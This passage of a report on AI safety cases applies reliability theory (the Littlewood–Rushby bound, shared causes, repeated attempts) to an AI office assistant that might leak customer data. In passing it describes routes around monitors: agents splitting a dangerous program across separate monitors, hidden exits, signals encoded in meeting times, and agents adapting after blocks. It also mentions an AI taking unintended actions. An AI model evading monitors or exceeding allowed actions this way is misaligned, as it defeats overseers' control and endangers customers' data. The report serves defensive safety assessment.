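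Separate monitors have the same weakness. Several agents may each compute a harmless-looking piece of a dangerous program and send it to another agent, which puts the pieces together. Each monitor sees only its own agent's part. A monitor that could read every agent's context would see the whole program, but *Pandora's Toolbox* notes that the agents may belong to different organisations.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the number of possible tool combinations grows exponentially with the number of tools, so nobody can check them all. Thirty tools, for example, have more than a billion combinations. For some rules, though, an inspector can do a single check of everything the agent has installed. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) points out that if a combination of skills is safe, each skill in it is safe too. So if the full set gives the agent no way to send data out,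 no smaller combination of those tools does either. The inspector needs an accurate description of what each tool can do and has to repeat the check whenever someone adds a tool.

### New versions of a model or module

Updates can change a system's skills without anyone adding a tool. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, studied updates to the software modules that control a simulated robot arm. They treated every new version as a candidate that had to pass four checks before it could replace the old one:

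- Existing software can still call it correctly.
- The current safety rules still constrain it sufficiently.
- Its behaviour has not become unsafe.
- The system can still stop it or return to the previous version.

Qin and colleagues tested six rounds of updates. Installing every new version without checks gave a task success rate of 72.9%, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. With checks, the success rate was 67.4% and no activations were unsafe. Isolated tests alone would have missed 40% of the faults found by running the new version in the background alongside the old one. Returning to the old version after problems appeared worked in only 79.8% of cases, so being able to undo an update is a poor substitute for checking it first. All the tests were run in simulation, and the exact rates may not carry over to language models.

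A new language model may have skills that its predecessor lacked, and further training can restore skills that a developer had removed.

### Changes that should reopen the case

David and colleagues classify changes to a system whose safety depends on a monitor with exact rules. In the simplest version of their model, a change preserves the guarantee if every relevant effect still has to pass through the monitor. If each change in a series meets this condition, the system still obeys its contract at the end. Replacing the language model meets the condition because the proof does not rely on any assumptions about the language model. Adding a tool meets it only if the tool is properly confined.

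A safety case that uses other arguments needs a longer list of triggers:

| Change | Argument from missing authority | Argument from missing skill | Argument from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model or further training | Still holds if the boundary is unchanged, but review any assumption about skill | Repeat the tests | Exact rules still hold, but measure error rates again |
| New tool, credential or connection | Inspect the whole set again, unless the boundary already confines the addition | Repeat the tests if it supplies knowledge or helps the model work | Check that its actions pass through the monitor |
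| New behaviour in a connected service or agent | Check for new routes to the harm | Repeat the tests if it supplies knowledge | Check for routes around the monitor |
| New attack method | Check whether it breaks the boundary | Repeat the tests with the new method | Measure the miss rate again |
| New monitor version or threshold | No effect unless the boundary depends on the monitor | No effect | Measure both error rates again |

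An argument from missing authority becomes outdated mainly through identifiable changes. If the company's records are complete and nobody has changed version A or anything connected to it, last year's inspection is still good evidence, though a newly discovered flaw in the sandbox would weaken it. An argument from missing skill can become outdated even if the system stays the same, because people outside the company keep finding better ways to use models. The margin between the test results and the danger threshold then shrinks without any trace in the company's records.

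Whether a monitor becomes less accurate as models improve depends on the rule it applies. A check that compares addresses with a list stays as accurate as before, but a classifier that judges meaning may miss more once attackers have studied it or a new model phrases things differently. The operator can at least update the classifier and measure it again, without having to show that the model lacks a skill.

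A safety case should also be reopened after an incident, even if nothing in the system has changed, because the incident may reveal a route that was open all along. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions during evaluations and internal use.

These triggers work only if the company hears about the change. A supplier can alter a connected service or replace a hosted model without notice, so the safety case should also have an expiry date, after which the company repeats its inspections and tests even if its records show no changes.

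## Combining both arguments in one safety case

Even a careful inspection can miss an exit, so a company may not want to rely only on the absence of a capability. It could keep version A of the office assistant, which has no email tool, and add a monitor on everything that leaves the assistant's machine. In this combined design, version C, customer data gets out only if there is an unintended exit and the monitor misses the data.

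Version B also uses both arguments, but its risks add up. Its monitor covers email and an argument from absence covers every other exit, so a single failure can cause a leak. If the monitor misses 2% of leaks and there is a 1% chance of a forgotten exit, the risk per attempt is up to about 3%. In version C, a leak requires both safeguards to fail, and under the right conditions the risk is 1% of 2%, or 0.02%.

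### The Littlewood–Rushby bound

The conditions come from reliability theory. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a system with two safeguards, either of which can make it safe. A demand is an occasion when one of them has to act, such as an attempt to send customer data out. Safeguard A is complex and fails on a share p_A of demands. Safeguard B is so simple that it may be perfect, which means that it will never fail, however long it is in use. The probability that it is imperfect is p_B. In version C, safeguard A is the monitor and safeguard B is the missing exit. Littlewood and Rushby prove that:

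`P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B`

The proof has four steps:

1. The system fails only if both safeguards fail on the same demand.
2. A perfect B never fails, so a system failure means that B is imperfect.
3. The chance of a system failure is therefore at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect. This allows for the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does.
4. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design and is the same for every demand. For someone who already knows p_A, it gives no information about whether A will fail this time, so the two probabilities multiply.

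Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, use an urn to explain how a fixed fact can have a probability. The urn contains a ball for every program that a comparable team could have written for the same task with the same methods, and the black balls are the inadequate programs. Writing the program is like drawing one ball. For version C, the urn would contain every deployment that could have passed the company's inspection, and p_B would be the share of them with a hidden exit.

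### Why two failure rates do not multiply

The fourth step fails if safeguard B is a second monitor with a failure rate of its own. Some leaks are harder to spot than others, so each monitor is more likely to miss a leak that the other has missed. If 10% of leaks are well disguised, and each monitor misses 20% of these and none of the rest, then each misses 2% of all leaks. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.04%, but 0.4% of leaks (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2) get past both monitors, ten times as many. This happens even if the monitors share no code and their misses on disguised leaks are independent.

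The general formula adds a correction to the product:

`p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)`

Here p_B is an ordinary failure rate, and θ_A and θ_B describe how hard each demand is for each safeguard. Their covariance, which assessors can rarely measure, is large if the same demands are hard for both. In the example it is 0.0036, nine times the product.

In *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012) describe a range of possibilities, from two programs that never fail together to two whose failures always coincide. Independence is a single point on this range. At the bad end, the pair is only as reliable as the better program. In several experiments, separately written programs failed together more often than independence would predict, though a second program still helped on average. Using deliberately different methods for the two programs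 might make them fail together less often than independence would predict, but an assessor could hardly be certain that it had.

The bound still applies if safeguard B is not an absent capability but a short, verified gate that compares addresses with a list, because such a gate could also be perfect. A language model that judges what an email means could not serve as B, because it is expected to make mistakes.

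### The Sizewell B reactor

The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. In the early 1990s, one of the two researchers had worked on the difficult assessment of the system that shuts down its reactor in an emergency. The primary protection system ran on about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it was free of faults. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler.

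*The use of proof in diversity arguments* (Littlewood, 2000) describes a case in which a primary and a secondary system together had to fail on no more than one demand in ten million (10⁻⁷). The evidence supported a failure rate of 10⁻³ for the primary system, and assessors regarded 10⁻⁴ as a very cautious figure for the secondary one. Multiplying the two gave exactly the required 10⁻⁷. The assessors knew that the failures might not be independent, but hoped that their caution about the secondary system would make up for any dependence.

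Littlewood objected that this traded caution about one quantity against optimism about another, without estimating how large the caution or the optimism was. He proposed instead to argue from the secondary system's simplicity that it was probably perfect. A 10⁻⁴ probability of imperfection would give the same 10⁻⁷, on a more plausible assumption. He still had to assume that the primary system's failures were independent of the secondary system's imperfection. The 2012 proof showed that this independence follows once the two probabilities are known.

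The product of the two failure probabilities covers only the demands that both safeguards are meant to handle. A minister told Parliament that a reactor's primary system would protect against all faults and its secondary system only against "the less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989). The reactor therefore depended on the primary system alone for the rarest faults.

### A thousand attempts

The bound applies to a single demand, but someone trying to get data out of a company may try many times. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give a formula for the chance that a program which may be free of faults survives n independent demands. Applied to version C, it gives the chance that no data leaks in n attempts:

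`(1 − p_B) + p_B × (1 − p_A)ⁿ`

The first term doesn't depend on n. If there is no hidden exit, the thousandth attempt fails just as the first one did. With p_A = 0.02 and p_B = 0.01, the chance of at least one leak is as follows:

| Independent attempts | Monitor alone | Absence alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 18% | 1% | 0.18% |
| 100 | 87% | 1% | 0.87% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 1% | 1.00% |

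The column for absence alone assumes that every attempt succeeds if there is a hidden exit. The monitor alone has about a two-in-a-billion chance of catching all 1,000 attempts (0.98¹⁰⁰⁰).

The chance of a leak can't rise above 1%, however many attempts there are, because the hidden exit either exists throughout or not at all. Treating each attempt as an independent 0.02% risk would wrongly give an 18% chance of a leak over 1,000 attempts.

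After 1,000 attempts, the monitor has hardly reduced the chance that some data leaks, but it still limits how much leaks. If a hidden exit exists, all 1,000 attempts succeed without a monitor and about 20 succeed with one. This reduction matters a great deal if each attempt carries a different customer's record, but very little if the first successful message contains the whole customer list.

These figures hold only if the attempts are independent. In a nuclear plant, demands may come months apart, and Zhao and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat them as independent. An AI agent can try again within seconds, using a message based on the one the monitor just blocked. If the agent sends the same message each time and the monitor always reacts the same way, 1,000 attempts are no more dangerous than one. But if the agent learns from each block, the miss rate may rise with every attempt.

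### When the first catch ends all attempts

The monitor reduces the risk much more if the company stops the assistant for good the first time the monitor catches it trying to leak data. Data then gets out only if the first attempt succeeds, since catching that attempt prevents all the others. The chance of any leak is 2% with the monitor alone and 0.02% with both safeguards, however many attempts the assistant would otherwise have made.

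This works only if catching one attacker stops everyone who might try. If ten outsiders attack separately and each catch stops only one of them, the chance of a leak rises to about 18% with the monitor alone and 0.18% with both. Several copies of the same assistant would cause the same problem unless catching one stopped them all.

A company must also act quickly when it detects a problem. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through a safety case for an imaginary robotics company that uses an AI agent to write product code. The company claims that it would take the agent down if it detected a problem. The challenges to this claim include the delay between detection and response, growth in the agent's abilities during the period the claim covers, and code already in shipped robots, which switching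 the agent off would not fix.

Stopping at every alarm disrupts work if many alarms are false. Version B's assistant sends 50 emails a day, so a false-block rate of 1% would stop it about every other day. A false alarm can also be dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby describe a 1997 American Airlines flight on which a monitor rejected the aircraft's roll rate as too high to be real and registered a failed data connection. But the aircraft was stalling and the readings were correct. The false alarm triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover.

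The assistant in version C has no legitimate reason to send anything out, so version C should have far fewer false alarms than version B. The monitor can flag every outgoing message without judging whether it contains customer data. This rule would probably miss fewer than 2% of leaks on the connections the monitor watches.

### Where independence fails

For an AI system, the weakest point in the proof is probably its fourth step. A hidden exit is by definition one that the inspectors overlooked, and whoever installed the monitor may have overlooked it too. If the calendar service mails data to outside guests from its own server, a monitor on the assistant's machine will miss every such message. Its 2% miss rate applies only to routes that it watches. The general form of the bound is:

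`P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × p_B`

If half of the possible hidden exits bypass the monitor, the first factor is 0.51 instead of 0.02, and the risk per attempt is 0.51% instead of 0.02%. The monitor then only halves the risk of version A. The company can avoid most of this increase by placing the monitor where all traffic leaves its network, rather than beside the tools it already knows about.

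A single cause may also disable both safeguards. If one administrator's account controls both the network rules and the monitor, an intruder who takes over the account could open an exit and switch off the monitor. A mistaken requirement would have the same effect. If the company decides that order histories are not customer data, the inspectors will ignore exits that carry order histories, and the monitor will let the histories through. In its guidance, ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, treats it as a necessary part of defence in depth that each level of protection is independently effective.

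Littlewood and Rushby account for shared causes with a third number, C, the probability of a fault that defeats both safeguards:

`P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B`

In their example, C is 10⁻⁵, p_A is 10⁻³ and p_B is 10⁻², so the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, half of it due to C. British assessors commonly reject claimed failure probabilities below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, however strong the evidence, because some doubt about shared causes always remains. If C is 0.1% for version C of the assistant, the risk per attempt is about 0.12%, and five sixths of it comes from shared causes, so improving the monitor further would barely reduce the risk.

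### Dependence between two beliefs

The proof takes p_A and p_B as known, but an assessor has to estimate both, and the estimates may be linked. Suppose the assessor thinks the company's IT department is equally likely to be careful or careless. If it is careful, the assessor would put p_A at 1% and p_B at 0.2%. If it is careless, the estimates would be 3% and 1.8%. The averages are 2% and 1%, as before, and their product is 0.02%. But the average of the two products is 0.028%, which is 40% higher, because a poor monitor and a hidden exit tend to occur at the same company.

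This differs from a shared cause in the system itself, because within each kind of department the monitor's misses are independent of hidden exits. The link exists only because the assessor doesn't know which kind of department it is, so better information would remove it. A single miss during testing can have a similar effect, since it may make the assessor wonder whether the department also overlooked an exit.

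Littlewood and Rushby suggest making C large enough to cover this dependence as well. They also report a later method by Littlewood and Povyakalo that makes no assumption about how the beliefs are linked. Its rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 2% and 90% confident that p_B is below 1% can be at least 85% confident that the product is below 0.02%.

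### When trust in the absence silences the monitor

People who are sure that a system can't do something have little reason to monitor for it. Littlewood noted that if the secondary system at a plant like Sizewell B were perfect, engineers could stop treating the primary one as critical, but that anyone is unlikely to achieve such certainty in practice.

If the company switches off version C's monitor, the risk per attempt rises from 0.02% to 1%, the same as for version A. A safety case that still multiplies the two numbers would understate the risk by a factor of 50. The monitor has probably never raised an alarm, which may make switching it off look sensible. But there would also be no alarms if nobody had yet tried the hidden exit, or if the monitor was broken.

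Anthropic's cyber evaluations in 2026 ran without the usual classifiers, so monitoring was missing where the safety argument depended most on absent capabilities. Littlewood and Rushby argue that a monitor is redundant if the safety case is sound, and that its purpose is to protect against flaws in that case. Confidence in the safety case is therefore a poor reason to remove the monitor.

A rule in the software can silence a monitor in the same way. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the pumps was generating correct commands but could not transmit them. A separate unit measured the fuel and produced a low-fuel warning, but the warning system ignored it unless both fuel-control computers had failed. The backup warning therefore depended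 on a judgement about whether the computers it backed up were working. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms.

The company can guard against this by sending a dummy record every day through an exit it has deliberately opened. If the monitor raises no alarm, somebody has to find out why. This gives staff a reason to keep the monitor running even though it has never caught a real leak.

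### What counts as evidence

The two numbers need different evidence. A failure rate such as p_A is estimated from tests. If a monitor misses a share p of leaks, it catches n independent test leaks in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes the rule as very accurate for large n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a certain complication. After 60 operations without that complication, a surgeon can say with 95% confidence only that the risk is below 5%.

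To show a miss rate below 2%, a company therefore needs about 150 test leaks without a miss. To show a rate below 0.1%, it needs 3,000. A single miss raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Testing becomes impractical for very small rates. In *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, Rushby considers it feasible to demonstrate a failure rate of about 10⁻⁴ per demand, but calculates that demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take 114,000 years of testing.

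The tests must also represent real use. The textbook chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* gives three requirements: the software must be exactly the same version throughout, the test conditions must match the intended use, and the testers must detect every failure. It adds that nearly meeting these requirements is not enough, because a small change in the input can greatly change what software does. Matching the intended use is the hardest requirement to meet for a monitor that faces an adversary.

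No number of tests can establish that a program is perfect. Zhao and colleagues report that under the most cautious assumptions, even an infinite run of successes need not increase confidence in perfection, since a program that fails extremely rarely would probably produce the same record. Littlewood argues that the evidence has to be logical, such as a proof that a simple program does what its specification requires, and reasons to believe the specification is right. The equivalent for a missing exit is a complete inspection and an argument that no combination of the listed operations leads outside. Finding an exit would refute the claim entirely, while a missed leak only raises the estimate of p_A.

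p_B is harder to estimate. Littlewood and Rushby admit there was no experience of assessing such probabilities, though they consider 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible for formally verified software. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, suggest looking at earlier products of the same process. If a company had audited 300 comparable deployments that passed inspection and found no hidden exits, the rule of three would put p_B below 1%. But the audits may have missed exits too, and few companies have 300 comparable deployments. The 1% used here is an assumption and may well be optimistic for software that changes every week.

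Strigini and Povyakalo also explain why a high probability of perfection is rarely enough. A 90% probability that software has no faults gives at least a 90% chance that it never fails, however long it is used. But regulators and the public would want to know what happens in the other 10% of cases, when the software might fail often. In version C, the monitor partly addresses this concern by limiting the damage if the capability turns out to be present.

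### The three safety cases written out

The three safety cases cover the same company over the coming year. In each, the safeguard must work even if the assistant itself is trying to send the data out.

Version A's top claim is that the assistant has no way to send customer data outside the company.

| Premise | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The list of tools, credentials and connections is complete | Automatic inventory at every start, connection tests from each machine the assistant can use | A supplier's tool sends files to its own servers |
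| No sequence of listed operations carries data out | Analysis of every path, including what connected services do with their input | The calendar service emails guests outside the company |
| The list stays accurate all year | Change records, blocked start if the inventory differs, repeated inspection | A supplier changes a service without notice |
| Nobody outside can read a hidden signal in what the assistant does | Review of everything about its activity that outsiders can see | Meeting times visible to outsiders encode a phone number |

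The case contains no failure rate, so the number of attempts doesn't matter. If any defeater is true, the claim is false and nothing else in the design stops the data.

Version B's top claim is that an attempt to send customer data out has at most a 3% chance of success, and that the company stops the assistant after the first attempt it catches.

| Premise | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
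| Every email passes through the monitor before it leaves | Inspection of the mail system, attempts to bypass the monitor | A second mail server accepts messages from the assistant |
| The monitor misses at most 2% of leaks | 150 representative test leaks without a miss | Attackers use a disguise that the red team never tried |
| A blocked email stays blocked | Tests that crash the monitor or overload it | The mail system releases held messages after an hour |
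| The chance of another exit is at most 1% | The same evidence as for version A | The same defeaters as for version A |
| The first catch ends all attempts | Timed drills, a switch that stops every copy | Staff treat the alarm as another false one |

Without the last premise, a reader could infer little about a whole year from the claim about a single attempt. Version B is also the only one of the three that lets the assistant write to customers, so the company may accept the higher risk.

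Version C's top claim is that an attempt has at most a 0.12% chance of success. This allows 0.1% for shared causes.

| Premise | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of a hidden exit is at most 1% | The evidence for version A, audits of earlier deployments | The earlier deployments were simpler |
| The monitor sees traffic on exits that nobody listed | Exits that testers open without telling the monitoring team | A connected service sends data from a server outside the monitored network |
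| The monitor misses at most 2% of leaks through such exits | 150 test leaks through exits of many kinds | The tests used plain text, but the leak is encrypted |
| The chance of a shared cause is at most 0.1% | Separate administrators and settings, separate reviews of what counts as customer data | One account can change both safeguards |
| The monitor keeps running | Daily dummy leaks, an alert if it stops | Somebody turns it off to save money |

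Version C depends most on its second premise, because without it the company would have to assume that the monitor misses everything. The fourth premise is the hardest to support, since no test measures a shared cause that nobody has thought of. If the company cannot defend 0.1%, it can still claim the 1% that the absent capability supports and present the monitor as extra protection without quantifying its effect.

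### Do AI safety cases neglect established practice?

Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for using the name of an established method while leaving out much of the work. In other industries, an operator first identifies the hazards, then eliminates those it can, reduces the risk from the rest, and has a named person accept the remaining risk. The safety case documents this process from the start of development until the system goes out of service. Without this process, they warn, a safety case may become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made.

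They also criticize the structure of published examples. Goemans and colleagues' template for cyberattacks puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of attack, without an argument to connect the two. A safety case for version A would have the same gap if it put the tool list directly under the claim that no data can leave. The second premise fills that gap by showing that the listed tools cannot be combined to send data out.

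Version C fits the established order fairly well, since the company removes the email tool first and then adds a monitor for the remaining risk. However, a series of protections doesn't always justify a very low estimate of risk. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a developer that trains a model on human feedback to make it refuse dangerous requests, then adds training in reasoning about safety rules to catch what the first method missed. Both methods change the same model, so a prompt that defeats one may well defeat the other, and the developer could not multiply their failure rates in a safety case.

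Feakins and colleagues cite a more radical objection from Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases for frontier AI make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, and that the objection really applies to cases written to justify a release.

Lee and colleagues come close to the opposite view from Feakins and colleagues, though they do not answer them directly. They argue that classical safety cases depend on a precise specification, known ways of failing and a design that stays the same after approval. But developers discover what an AI model can do only after training it. There is also often no agreed correct answer to test against, so a safety case may have to argue that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. They conclude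 that traditional methods are not enough on their own.

The two positions are easier to reconcile for a system with several parts than for a model alone. Version A's boundary is ordinary software with a specification, so engineers can inspect it much as they would a railway signal. A monitor based on a language model has no such specification, so its safety case needs the kinds of evidence that Lee and colleagues describe. Feakins and colleagues themselves doubt that mathematical proof will work for large neural networks. Version C doesn't need such a proof, because only the absence of the capability has to be perfect.

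Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that, with old and new methods alike, a company under time pressure and using AI tools that write fluent documents may produce a complete safety case that nobody there understands. They propose that the person who approves a system should write a short statement of what they understand and show that they can explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They devised tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them on anyone. For version C, a manager could be asked what happens to the risk if the monitor is off for a week. A manager who answers that nothing changes, because the assistant has no email tool, has not understood why the monitor is there.

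They also found that companies building on frontier models would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, but that developers do not currently provide one. Without one, the company can still inspect version A's boundary on its own, but it has to measure the monitor's miss rate itself for version B, and for version C if that version's monitor uses a language model.
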